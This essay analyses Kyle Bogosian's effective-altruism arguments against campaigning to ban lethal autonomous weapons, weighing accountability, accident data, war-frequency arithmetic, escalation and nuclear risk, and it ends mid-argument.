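# Kyle Bogosian (kbog) on lethal autonomous weapons as a cause for effective altruists

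## The two essays, their author and the campaign they opposed

A lethal autonomous weapon (LAW) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition covers a drone that searches an area by itself and strikes whatever its software classes as an enemy vehicle, but not a drone whose pilot picks the target remotely. The definitions in use differ mainly in wording. *Autonomous weapon*, a reference page on the EA Forum discussion website, uses the phrase "without further intervention by a human operator". Government experts at the United Nations provisionally agreed on similar wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

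Campaigners have pressed governments for years to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, but there is no treaty yet. In November 2026, the 128 states in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms, could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Kyle Bogosian, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as kbog, argued that effective altruists should not help this campaign, first in an August 2017 post, *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, and then at much greater length in *On AI Weapons* (2019).

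Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find where effort and money do the most good. Its members call a problem a cause area when they consider devoting resources to it. They usually judge it by its scale (how much is at stake), its neglectedness (how few people already work on it) and its tractability (how far more work would help). Bogosian disagrees with the campaigners mostly about scale, because he doubts that stopping these weapons would prevent harm on balance. If he is right, the problem's neglectedness and tractability hardly matter, because success would bring no net benefit.

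### The open letter and the first essay

On 20 August 2017 the founders of more than a hundred robotics and AI companies published the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an appeal to the convention's member states. The signatories included Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The convention's new expert group on autonomous weapons had been due to meet for the first time the next day, but the meeting was cancelled because a few states had not paid their contributions. The founders warned of a "third revolution in warfare". They wrote that fighting would move too fast for people to follow, that despots and terrorists would turn the weapons on civilians, and that hackers might make the weapons misbehave.

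Their request was vague. They implored the states "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", without using the word "ban". The word does appear in the accompanying press release, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons and on advanced AI, republished as *Killer robots* (2017). According to the release, 116 founders from 26 countries were urging the UN to ban the weapons' use internationally. Morris (2017), covering the story for *Fortune* the same day, noticed the difference and called the letter "more circumspect". *The Guardian* reported a call for an outright ban, and James Madison University used the newspaper's headline as the title of its short notice of the article, *Elon Musk leads 116 experts calling for outright ban of killer robots* (2017).

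Bogosian linked to *The Guardian*'s article in his opening paragraph, so his first essay argues against a ban. This was a fair reading of the campaign, since Toby Walsh, the Sydney AI professor who helped to organise the letter, explicitly backed a ban in the press release and described an earlier letter of 2015, signed by thousands of researchers, as a call for one. But Bogosian's case against prohibition did not rule out lesser rules. Lee Sharkey, one of the first people to comment on the post, pointed out that not everyone in the field wants an outright ban, and that Bogosian had offered no argument against, say, minimum safety requirements. Bogosian agreed that regulation need not be bad, and replied that his first instinct was that the machines should follow the same laws and treaties that bind soldiers.

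Although the letter was the news, Bogosian wrote to effective altruists in particular because of FLI. In 2017 he did not know whether anyone in the movement had put resources into stopping the weapons, but he had heard many people in it talk about doing so and had watched FLI spend "nontrivial effort" collecting and publishing views against the weapons.

Bogosian drew partly on his experience in a field artillery unit, where a request for fire passes from an observer through a fire direction centre to the gun crews, and nobody along the way deliberates over the killing as a whole. His experience is good evidence about how an army divides up a decision to kill and who tends to be blamed when it goes wrong. It is weaker evidence about how software will fail, because serving in the artillery in the 2010s gave him no special insight into that.

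Bogosian is also a consequentialist, which means that he judges acts by their results. He gave little space to the view that being killed by a machine is wrong in itself, because he assumed that most of his readers were consequentialists too and because, as he put it, "this is a lazy forum post". Both essays answer that view only briefly. After publishing the first essay, he added a note at the end disclosing that he had just started work on a computer science research proposal for the Army Research Office, which funds research for the US Army. He wrote that he held his opinions before he began the proposal. Readers may therefore want to check his claims about the army's good incentives a little more carefully, but most of his arguments use premises that anyone can examine.

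The post takes the objections one at a time. Bogosian answers the charge that killing by machine is intrinsically worse by saying that soldiers already follow procedures when they kill, and that whoever set the procedure often gets the blame for a wrongful death. He grants that governments might go to war more often if they no longer risked soldiers, but he calculates that total casualties could rise or fall. He accepts that machines may start shooting sooner in a tense standoff, but notes that a country can accept money for a wrecked machine, which it cannot do for a dead soldier. He argues that an AI arms race adds little to the competition that civilian industry drives anyway, and that hackers could attack fighter jets and power plants as well as these weapons. He ends with a benefit: armies will demand unusually high standards of safety and reliability from machines that kill, effective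 altruists could help set those standards, and the standards might then be applied to other kinds of AI.

None of this shows that the weapons would save lives, and Bogosian did not say it did. He said that nobody had made a clear case that they would lead to more deaths, and that anyone who wants effective altruists to work against them needs such a case. This is a reasonable rule for spending scarce money, but it only weakly supports the unqualified title "Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons". When Sharkey objected to the title, Bogosian restated his view more carefully, writing that there is always something wrong with weapons but that he saw "nothing that makes AI weapons overall worse than ordinary ones".

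### The 2019 essay and its standard of comparison

*On AI Weapons* appeared on 13 November 2019. It incorporates the first post and answers some of the comments on that post. Its listed reading time on the Forum is 36 minutes. Bogosian states three conclusions at the start and repeats them at the end.

1. The weapons are more likely to be a good development than a bad one, though with enough uncertainty that a person could reasonably stay neutral. Effort against their development is therefore not justified.
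2. Anyone who still opposes them should work directly towards an international treaty that restricts them, and should not stir up general hostility to them in Western culture.
3. Concern should move away from accidents and moral dilemmas and towards the question of who would control the weapons in a domestic power struggle, which is "both more important and more neglected".

The first conclusion contains a step that is easy to miss. "More likely good than bad" is a statement about odds, and odds alone would not tell a consequentialist to stay out. If the bad outcomes were less likely but very much worse, opposing the weapons could still be the right bet. So Bogosian also needs a judgement about size, and he gives one in half a sentence: the pros do not outweigh the cons. (He must mean the pros and cons of campaigning. Read as a verdict on the weapons, the phrase would contradict him.)

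Bogosian changed his mind about domestic control. In 2017, Sharkey and another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, complained that his first post dealt with war between states and ignored what a government might do to its own people with an army that never disobeys. Bogosian conceded that robots could free a leader from worrying about the loyalty of police and soldiers, but thought the prospect "a little too far out and speculative to make plans around". Two years later he ranked it above critics' other concerns about the weapons, though he did not take it as a reason to oppose the technology.

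Bogosian found the existing arguments "pretty scattered and unstructured", so he sorted the possible effects under headings rather than answering any one author. The headings cover six topics: who is responsible for a wrongful death, whether sparing soldiers makes war more frequent, how the machines would behave in battle, how military demand would affect AI research in general, what happens in conflicts inside a country, and what side effects the campaign has. Under most headings, he asks whether the autonomous weapon is worse than the soldier or piloted machine it would replace. He counts wrongful killings against the weapon only if it would commit them more often than they do.

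Bogosian discusses a worry, which he gets from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, that autonomous weapons weaken restraint by putting more psychological distance between the killer and the killed. Whether the distance grows can depend on who is compared. It clearly grows if an infantryman who sees his target is compared with a commander who sends out machines, but Bogosian calls this a false comparison. The machine replaces the infantryman and has almost no psychology, while the commander was there before and remains. A commander who sends machines is about as far from the killing as one who sends infantry, so by his reasoning little has changed.

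Bogosian is right that critics often make the wrong comparison. But his own comparison, of commander with commander, leaves out the soldier, who could also refuse to carry out an order, and automation removes that check. He does count this loss when he discusses domestic power struggles, where he worries that machines might fire on a crowd when human troops would sometimes refuse.

The standard is also much less useful for judging a weapon that would let someone do what nobody could do before than for judging a machine that takes over a job a person does now, because there is no soldier or pilot to compare the new weapon with. FLI came to base much of its case on such weapons.

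### Reception, and a reply written blind

The first commenter on the 2019 essay called it one of the best single articles for someone new to the subject and urged Bogosian to submit it to a journal, which they thought would require only some references and a little editing. Bogosian replied that he would revise it and look into publishing it. The commenter said they agreed with about 95 per cent of the points, but thought Bogosian underestimated the harm that would result if autocrats and terrorists got hold of the technology. They also warned that his favourable view of Western military interventions would end the conversation with most people who want a ban. Bogosian partly conceded the point about autocrats, writing that the exchange had made him realise that any gain in state stability would probably go disproportionately to bad regimes.

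Another reader questioned a sentence near the beginning, where Bogosian wrote that as far as he could tell there had been "no serious analysis" of whether the weapons would be a good development. The reader asked whether he meant to dismiss everything Stuart Russell had written. Russell, an AI researcher, had signed the 2017 letter and had warned in the accompanying release of "vast swarms of lethal microdrones". Bogosian apologised for the wording and said he had meant that nobody had weighed all the pros and cons together, as opposed to studying one or two problems such as terrorism with swarms. This claim is much narrower and more believable, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. The reader had also pointed out that the essay was presented as a review yet gave Russell's work no prominent place. A comprehensive weighing also still depends on how well it handles the one or two problems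 that specialists consider the worst.

A year later, on 11 November 2020, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, published FLI's fullest case to effective altruists, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He had not read Bogosian when he wrote it. He began by saying that he had the strong impression that parts of the movement were sceptical about the issue, but had not seen their argument "made in any detail or in writing". He then argued that the problem is important, tractable and neglected, which is almost word for word the test effective altruists use to assess cause areas.

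A commenter then pointed Aguirre to Bogosian's two sceptical posts on the Forum. Aguirre read at least one of them and wrote a long response, which the website lost when it asked him to log in. Instead of rewriting it, he posted a short list of differences. FLI put more weight on the weapons' potential for mass destruction and on escalation into war between great powers. It also regarded stigma as a necessary step towards a treaty, whereas Bogosian had advised those who still opposed the weapons to seek a treaty without stirring up hostility. Bogosian soon answered Aguirre's post in a long comment, Aguirre replied point by point, and most of their exchange is in that thread. Neither man's main text was a rebuttal of the other's, so if one of them doesn't address an argument, he may not have encountered it yet.

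In 2020 or later, Bogosian replied to a reader who found the 2019 text's treatment of China simplistic. He pointed to his newer essay on Chinese power and said it was "high time that I rewrote and updated this article". He also said his views had shifted somewhat. In 2019 he had thought it unclear whether Western counterinsurgency campaigns (efforts to defeat an armed rebellion, often among civilians) do good or harm to local people, but he had since come to view them more favorably.

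## Accountability, accidents and deaths when machines replace soldiers

Critics of lethal autonomous weapons often warn that nobody will be held responsible when one of them kills the wrong person. Bogosian thinks the phrase "holding someone responsible" is too vague to argue about, so in the 2019 essay he asks what people want from punishment. Victims, their families and their compatriots want to see justice done, and a state that punishes its own soldier for a war crime shows outsiders that it disowns the act. Punishment also gives armies and companies a reason to prevent future failures.

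For both purposes, Bogosian considers the same people in turn. The operational commander is to blame if she sent the weapon somewhere the risks weren't worth taking, and the tactical commander or range safety officer if they used it wrongly or took too few precautions. Maintenance staff may have missed a defect. The procurement team may have written bad requirements or failed to check that the weapon met them, and the manufacturer may have delivered a weapon that didn't work as advertised. In 2017 he had simply blamed the engineer or programmer whose procedures were bad.

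Sometimes the weapon will kill a bystander even though all of these people did their jobs properly. Bogosian expects less anger in such cases, because people may see a tragedy rather than a crime. If they still want a culprit, the bureaucracy can find a scapegoat, as it does now. A scapegoat may satisfy a grieving family, but punishing someone who did nothing wrong teaches engineers very little about preventing similar deaths.

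An accident in Taiwan shows that people can be held accountable, at least partly, when an automatic weapon kills. In September 1994 the frigate Cheng Kung was practising with its Phalanx, an automatic gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. The gun fired on the aircraft towing the practice target and killed the four civilians aboard. The captain had ordered automatic mode, no spotter stood on deck, and the weapons officer had mistaken a radio reply for clearance to fire. Investigators easily identified people to blame, and a court martial gave three of the ship's officers probation rather than prison. A court in Taipei ordered the military to repay the insurer for the aircraft. The pilot's son complained that the captain had taken the blame for others.

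In a comment on the 2019 essay, Tommaso pointed to the International Criminal Court's poor record and to the use of cluster bombs in Laos and Agent Orange in Vietnam, neither of which led to major trials. Bogosian answered that a critic has to show that accountability would be worse with autonomous weapons than without them, and that if war crimes are so rarely punished now, this even suggests "we have nothing to lose". Bogosian is right to ask for that comparison, but Tommaso's examples are more awkward for him than he allowed. Planners, buyers and manufacturers chose cluster bombs and Agent Orange, and people like them make up most of the chain of responsibility once the soldier has gone. If courts sometimes convict a soldier for shooting a prisoner but almost never convict ministry officials for buying a bad weapon, automation moves responsibility towards the people least likely to face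 trial.

Bogosian argues that public backlash, as well as the courts, can help prevent harm. He cites COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. After the news organisation ProPublica argued that its results were racially biased, the backlash gave developers a reason to take care, although nobody had identified a guilty individual. He admits that such pressure is "fickle and unreliable" and would prefer proper institutional rules. He expects governments to close any gaps in existing laws in the time it would take to negotiate a ban, but progress has been slow. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, found that countries were fielding military AI with no binding standards for its design, validation or deployment.

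Bogosian concedes one weakness, automation bias, which is people's tendency to trust a machine more than they should. An officer who assumes that the software has checked for civilians may not check himself, and the threat of punishment works badly on someone who doesn't think he is taking a risk. Bogosian expects the bias to shrink as soldiers get used to the machines, and he doubts that it is worse than their habit of leaving responsibility to other people. But experience with a machine is less helpful if the machine changes, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that models advising commanders may drift over time in ways that operators cannot detect. What an operator has learned about when to distrust a model may then no longer apply.

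Bogosian gives less weight to the objection that a machine kills without moral deliberation, because he does not think soldiers deliberate much either. He writes that infantry often fire at a position rather than a person, and that they follow memorised rules of engagement, which he calls "an algorithm" for deciding when they may use deadly force. In his artillery example, the nearest thing to deliberation is the fire direction centre's check of the requested coordinates for civilians and friendly troops. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks soldiers weigh the morality of every killing, but it is a weaker defence of autonomous weapons than he suggests. In the artillery procedure, one person chooses the target and another can refuse the request before the gun fires. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human decision, so those checks have to be in the software or in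 the decision to launch.

### Telling friends, enemies and civilians apart

Bogosian reasons from what armies will buy rather than from guesses about how accurate the software is. An army will not field a weapon that shoots its own soldiers, so the weapon must be able to tell friendly uniforms from enemy ones. He argues that a machine that can do this can also tell enemy uniforms from civilian clothes. Armies also have their own reasons to limit harm to bystanders. If an army is careless and undisciplined, he thinks replacing its soldiers with machines that are easier to control matters even more.

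The argument is weakest where it moves from recognizing uniforms to sparing civilians. An army knows roughly where its own troops are, can give them radio beacons, and can send the weapon where none of them will be. It has none of these advantages with civilians. Many fighters wear no uniform, and enemy soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded still wear theirs, although the law forbids attacking them. A weapon that never harms its own side could therefore still kill people on the other side whom it should have spared.

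Navies have fielded an automatic gun, the Phalanx, that cannot recognise friendly forces. It does not use the identification signals that friendly aircraft transmit, and instead classifies a contact by its speed, its course and whether it could still hit the ship. This works well enough because few harmless objects approach a warship the way a missile does, but the Phalanx has hit friendly targets in less orderly settings. In 1991 the Phalanx on the American frigate Jarrett locked on to decoy material that the battleship Missouri had fired to confuse a missile, and four of its rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target, although investigators blamed a gunnery officer who had given the order to fire too early.

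In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*, Aguirre argues that making a weapon effective may be much simpler than making it lawful, and he suspects that this gap is wider for weapons than for any other use of AI. Bogosian had replied to a version of this worry a year earlier, saying that common sense is certainly important for fighting but may not be one of the main things that keep soldiers from causing accidents. A machine without it might be very good at avoiding accidents and still be of little use in battle. This may be true of some kinds of common sense, such as the ability to tell an ambush from a traffic jam, which helps to win a battle. But recognising that a man digging beside a road at night is a farmer mainly keeps him from being killed by mistake.

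His argument also depends on armies knowing how competent a weapon is when they adopt it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that they will, because modern AI is brittle, meaning its performance can drop sharply in conditions unlike those it was trained in. A targeting model trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and an army that has validated its weapon only in temperate Europe may not discover a weakness until it fights somewhere else. These examples are hypothetical, but they give a reason to expect such failures to appear in use rather than in testing.

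Bogosian claims only that accidents might become either more or less common at first, and that machines will be robustly safer in the very long run. He also thinks the soldiers automation keeps out of danger could easily outnumber any extra victims. His only numerical example is again the Phalanx.

He counts two people dead in accidents with the gun. In 1983 debris from a target drone struck the frigate Antrim and killed a civilian instructor, and in 1989 rounds aimed at a falling drone hit the bridge of another American ship and killed an officer. Against these two he sets the gunners whom the navy would have needed without automation. Four American ships that carried the gun lost 71 people to a missile strike, a suicide bombing and two collisions, out of about 1,000 crew. Between them they had nine Phalanxes. He imagines eighteen hand-operated turrets in their place, with 36 extra gunners,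 and gives those gunners the same death rate:

71 / 1,000 × 36 ≈ 2.5 deaths

By his count, automation leads to about half a death fewer, and the two sides would be equal with 28 extra gunners instead of 36. He leaves out the four people who died off Taiwan, and adding them would raise the gun's toll to six. They can't simply be added, because he also leaves out sailors in foreign navies whom the gun may have spared. His count is not much evidence either way, since including one overlooked accident can reverse the result.

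The missiles that the Phalanx gun stops are a better argument for it. In January 2024, a Phalanx on the destroyer Gravely shot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within a mile of the ship. A hit could have killed many more sailors than Bogosian's figure of 2.5. But Aguirre knew of nobody who wanted to prohibit automated defences on ships, so this success does little to settle the dispute about weapons that target people.

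### How many more wars would cancel the gain

According to the moral hazard argument, governments that no longer risk their soldiers will go to war more readily. In the Munk Debates' *Military Technology Debate*, the philosopher Peter Asaro argued that automation encourages more war "because it's going to be cheaper". Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, argued there that autonomy has already made war more humane. Both could be right if there are more wars but each kills fewer people.

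Bogosian finds it suspicious that nobody uses this argument against body armour, which also keeps soldiers alive, but he still calculates how much more frequent wars would have to become for total deaths to rise. Suppose a war kills D people and a share c of them are civilians. If both armies become fully automated and nothing else changes, each war kills only the c × D civilians, so total deaths rise only if wars become more than 1/c times as frequent. Wars would have to more than double in frequency if the civilian share is 50%, his working figure, or become more than 1.33 times as frequent if it is 75%. He thinks both unlikely, because states would still fear for their own civilians and have many other reasons to stay at peace.

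The 50% comes from William Eckhardt's 1989 survey of wars across several centuries. Bogosian also gathered figures for recent wars, most of them between states. The last column below applies his rule to some of these wars.

| War | Deaths, as Bogosian gives them | Civilian share | Wars must become this many times as frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falklands, 1982 | 900 military, 3 civilian | 0.3% | about 300 |
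| Gulf War, 1991 | 105,000–125,000 military, 8,500–26,000 civilian | 8–17% | 6–13 |
| Donbas, from 2014 | 10,000 military, 3,300 civilian | 25% | 4 |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | 57,700 military, 38,200 civilian | 40% | 2.5 |
| Russia and Georgia, 2008 | 350 military, 400 civilian | 53% | 1.9 |
| Kosovo, 1998–99 | 2,500–5,000 military, 13,548 civilian | 73–84% | 1.2–1.4 |

The Kosovo row contains a mistake. Bogosian almost certainly took a total for a civilian figure and then added the fighters a second time. *Online Memorials*, a web directory, gives 13,549 names for the Kosovo Memory Book, a list of the war's dead and missing that includes both fighters and civilians. The Humanitarian Law Center's *On the occasion of Human Rights Day* (2014) gives a slightly earlier count from the same database, with 13,517 people, including 10,305 civilians. The corrected civilian share is 76%, which is still within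 Bogosian's range, so the mistake is harmless. The total looks sound, since Kosovo's first official list has 13,227 names, according to Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Unveils First Official Figures of Wartime Victims* (2026).

Tommaso objected that wars with more victims should count for more. Bogosian replied that the Iran–Iraq War, whose death toll is very uncertain, would then dominate the result, but that civilians would be a minority of the dead with or without it. He is right. Pooling the other ten wars on his list, using the midpoint of each range, gives a civilian share of about 29%, so his working figure of 50% favors his critics.

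Those figures leave out people who die later from disease and disorder. Bogosian notes that the damage to public health in Iraq after 1991 could bring the Gulf War's civilian toll to several hundred thousand. At 300,000, civilians would make up about 72% of the deaths, and wars would need to become only 1.4 times as frequent to cancel out the lives saved by replacing soldiers. He answers that sanctions and frozen conflicts also kill indirectly. That matters if wars would replace sanctions and frozen conflicts, but the margin would still be narrower than those in the table.

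The rule also doesn't estimate how much more often governments would fight. Bogosian partly addressed this in the 2017 post, using his undergraduate paper on the expected utility of war and the same 50% share. He found that robots would raise total casualties only if governments valued the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines at more than a third of the whole cost of a war. If the two calculations count deaths in the same way, a one-third cut in the cost of war is enough to double its frequency in the older model. In 2017 he wrote that it "could go either way". In 2019 he called a doubling "highly unlikely", but he did not explain why lowering the cost of war would increase its frequency less than his earlier model implied.

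The war in Ukraine tests another assumption, that automation takes soldiers out of danger. Drones have not taken soldiers off the battlefield there, and soldiers still make up most of the dead. Some of the weapons may already choose their own targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Lancet, a Russian drone that crashes into its target, which reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting and is widely used. If civilians make up a share c of deaths and automation prevents only a fraction a of combatant deaths, the break-even point falls from 1/c to 1/(1 − a(1 − c)). With a civilian share of 50% and a tenth of soldiers' deaths prevented, about 5% more war would cancel the gain.

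Most drones in Ukraine have human pilots, so the harm they do to civilians is better evidence about pilots than about autonomous weapons. United Nations investigators concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians around Kherson, whom they could watch on live video. This finding supports Bogosian's practice of comparing machines with real soldiers rather than ideal ones. But if the attacks were policy, a machine that followed orders would probably not have spared those civilians either.

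In 2017 Bogosian also argued that a ban on autonomous weapons would leave much of the moral hazard in place, since remotely controlled vehicles keep soldiers as safe as autonomous ones do. This is a stronger argument against a ban than the casualty ratios, because it does not depend on guessing how often governments will fight.

### When only one side automates

The 1/c rule fits a war between two robot armies, but Western critics worry more about wars in which a rich country uses robots against insurgents without them. For the Iraq War, Bogosian gives figures of 4,800 coalition deaths, 35,000 enemy combatant deaths and 100,000 civilian deaths. If only the coalition had replaced its soldiers with machines, 4,800 people would have lived and 135,000 would still have died. A rise of about 3.6% (4,800 / 135,000) in the frequency of such wars would therefore cancel the gain. So would a rise of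 about 5% in civilian deaths per war, while machines that killed 5% fewer civilians would roughly double the gain.

NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 was even more lopsided. The Humanitarian Law Center's *Killed and missing in relation to the war in Kosovo* (2015) attributes 758 deaths to NATO, 453 of them civilian. NATO lost two people, neither in combat, so automation could have saved almost nobody on its side. But NATO was bombing to stop a Yugoslav campaign of killing and expulsion, and these figures don't account for any people the bombing may have saved.

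Bogosian's defence of autonomous weapons in such wars depends on people of that kind. He accepts that the moral hazard argument "makes more sense" here, but denies that less willingness to fight would be better. He argues that fear of casualties did little to stop the quick invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan, and that it mostly cuts short the long counterinsurgency campaigns that follow. He thinks these stability operations are good "at least half the time". As evidence, he says that America's withdrawal from Iraq in 2011 helped the Islamic State to grow, that too few foreign troops in Afghanistan helped the Taliban to recover, and that most Afghans in polls between 2006 and 2009 supported the American and NATO presence. He adds that the campaign against the Islamic State cost less than $200,000 per fighter killed, which he considers cheap.

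The first commenter on the essay objected that counting bodies is a very misleading way to measure whether an intervention worked. Bogosian said his figure was rough but not misleading. He agreed that the proper comparison is the cost of averting a death, but he had no data on how much harm an average fighter does. Tommaso thought the discussion was biased towards Western intervention. He wrote that the Islamic State might not have had room to expand in Iraq without the invasion, and that the Taliban still controlled half of Afghanistan after almost twenty years and 38,000 civilian deaths. Bogosian answered that Iraq under Saddam Hussein might have ended up like Syria, and that it is up to critics of AI weapons to show that interventions do harm. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 as American forces left. This is equally consistent with Bogosian's view that withdrawal lets insurgents return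 and Tommaso's view that the long war had achieved little that lasted.

Even if campaigns do succeed "at least half the time", that is not enough to support the argument, because a few disastrous campaigns can outweigh a larger number of modest successes. The figure also describes past campaigns, which governments thought worth their soldiers' lives. Automation would add campaigns that governments now decline to fight or give up early, and there is no reason to assume that these would succeed as often.

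Aguirre is also concerned about violence below the level of war. He writes that the United States has shown little reluctance to strike targets in certain countries with drones, and that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold further and let more countries do the same. When Bogosian replied that precise weapons had not made states much readier to go to war, Aguirre partly agreed. He thought the lower risk to the attacker had made a large difference to violence, though so far not to war. A count of wars, such as Bogosian's, would miss most of those strikes.

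Bogosian's own essay contains the most damaging evidence against his claim that more frequent counterinsurgency could easily be a good thing. He makes that claim on the condition that the machines have the same effects on the battlefield as human soldiers, but elsewhere he presumes that they won't. He cites a 2009 study by Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, who found that armies with more vehicles do worse against insurgents, and he expects autonomous weapons to alienate local people in the same way. Governments might overuse them to save soldiers' lives in the short term, to the detriment of the population. He therefore expects automation to work badly in the wars it is most likely to make more common. He counts this as only a small reason against the weapons, because armies would be unwise to use them among civilians before the AI is very competent, and because piloted robots would cause the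 same resentment. The point about piloted robots is a fair argument against a ban, but it doesn't show that the additional campaigns would do good.

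## Escalation, arms races and the link to AI safety

Counting the deaths in each war assumes that governments decide when to fight. Critics of autonomous weapons also fear wars that nobody decided on, in which machines on two sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. They often compare this with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive the American stock market down by around 10% within minutes, before it rebounded in less than an hour. A commenter on Bogosian's 2017 post imagined American and Chinese weapons starting an all-out war by mistake and stopping just as suddenly, with 100 million people dead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also draws the comparison with the flash crash, and notes that market crashes affect only money.

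Aguirre explains why better engineering might not remove the danger. An army wants to be able to predict what its own weapons will do. But if those weapons have to fight other weapons, an enemy who can predict them can exploit them, so each army has a reason to make its weapons less predictable as well as faster. Weapons slowed down so that people could step in would be at a disadvantage.

Bogosian saw little to worry about in 2017. He wrote that an army would be unlikely to use machines that made serious errors much more often than people, and that an accidental all-out war would require automation all the way up to the theatre commander. The commenter answered that finance was already heavily automated, and that an arms race could take armies from a few autonomous weapons to mostly automated forces fairly soon. Bogosian expected automation to be slow, since in seventy years tank crews had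 shrunk only from six to four and destroyer crews from 350 to 250. Crew sizes are a poor guide, because an army can change how its weapons behave with a software update. But his point about commanders is a good one, because if people still hold the senior commands, a skirmish between machines becomes a war only if those commanders let it. Much therefore depends on how they respond to the first losses.

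By 2019 he had conceded that the machines' speed and their brittleness in chaotic surroundings could make violence escalate more quickly. He concluded that "escalation problems will get worse", but gave two reasons to worry less. One was his earlier point that lost machines can be paid for. The other was that a state will be more hesitant to launch a surprise attack if it can't count on slow human reactions. In the 2020 debate he added that a lower threshold for conflict need not mean more expected war when each conflict is weighted by its severity.

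### How officers respond to a lost drone

The best evidence on the first reply comes from *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT. He randomly divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan a response to a shootdown. In the scenario, an invented country called Katunia had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a plane whose crew of four had died.

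None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three crewed-aircraft teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were the three crewed-aircraft teams. One player on a drone team joked, "Send them a bill for the MQ-1", which is roughly what Bogosian proposes. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

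Real incidents fit the pattern. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, Russia publicly ignored it, but after Turkey downed a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. When Iran destroyed a US Navy drone worth $130 million in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an airstrike.

So Bogosian was probably right that losing machines is less likely to cause escalation. The research is weaker evidence about the risk of a flash crash, because people fly Predators remotely and the players had thirty minutes to talk one another out of a strike. Autonomous weapons could exchange fire several more times before anyone held such a discussion. Lin-Greenberg also accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response, and that leaders may shoot down drones more readily if they expect no retaliation.

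A clash that starts between machines may also kill people, and autonomy could then make retaliation more likely. According to Ken Shulman's profile of Lin-Greenberg, he also found that security experts are more likely to retaliate when a rival's AI error kills their troops than when a human analyst's error does. Lin-Greenberg suspects they are angry at the rival for leaving a life-or-death decision to a machine. Bogosian considered who the victim would be, but not whether it matters if a human or a machine caused the death.

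Lin-Greenberg's work also bears on the claim about severity. *Game of Drones*, his earlier account of the project, argued that drones make conflict between states more frequent but less intense. He held much the same view in MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* (2025), saying that leaders now use force in a wider range of situations but the confrontations "are not necessarily escalating". This is close to what Bogosian told Aguirre. However, an average weighted by severity depends mostly on the rare conflicts that kill millions, and seven games about one lost aircraft can't show whether those become more or less likely. The Forge, an Australian defence website, likewise notes that the findings leave open how automation affects risk-taking more broadly.

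Bogosian thought the critics contradicted themselves by claiming both that autonomous weapons make escalation more dangerous and that the people who use them see them as free of risk. But both claims can be true. A commander who sends one drone across a border risks very little, but if many commanders do the same, a serious clash could become more likely for everyone.

### Surprise attack

The argument that fast reactions deter a surprise attack has some experimental support. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz which found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them. But having less control also makes an automated response harder to call off after a false alarm.

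Bogosian's argument also assumes that speed helps the defender. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how it might help an attacker instead. Autonomous weapons could knock out command posts and even nuclear weapons so quickly that a country would lose its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A surprise attack would then be more tempting, and every nuclear power would have to worry about suffering one. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* mentions speed and accidents among the risks, but concludes that the effect of AI will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities. Bogosian's deterrence argument is fairly strong if submarines and mobile missiles remain hard to find, but it mostly fails if autonomous weapons can hunt them down.

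Speed also matters because, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which might lead some states to let AI decide on nuclear launches. Several governments have given assurances that they won't, but the paper argues that not all nuclear powers can be counted on to refrain, citing the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. It also says, though, that AI might decide more rationally than people.

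### How small a nuclear risk cancels the gain

Aguirre thinks the possibility of nuclear war settles the matter. Suppose that a war is expected to kill N human combatants, and that it or a related war may turn into a nuclear war that kills M people. The probability of nuclear war is P₁ if people do the fighting and P₂ if autonomous weapons replace them. Even if automation saves all N combatants, it reduces expected deaths only if

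N > (P₂ − P₁) × M

Aguirre puts N at tens of thousands at most and M at between 1 and 7 billion. If N is 50,000 and M is 1 billion, automation does net harm if it raises the probability of nuclear war by more than 0.005 percentage points, or one chance in 20,000.

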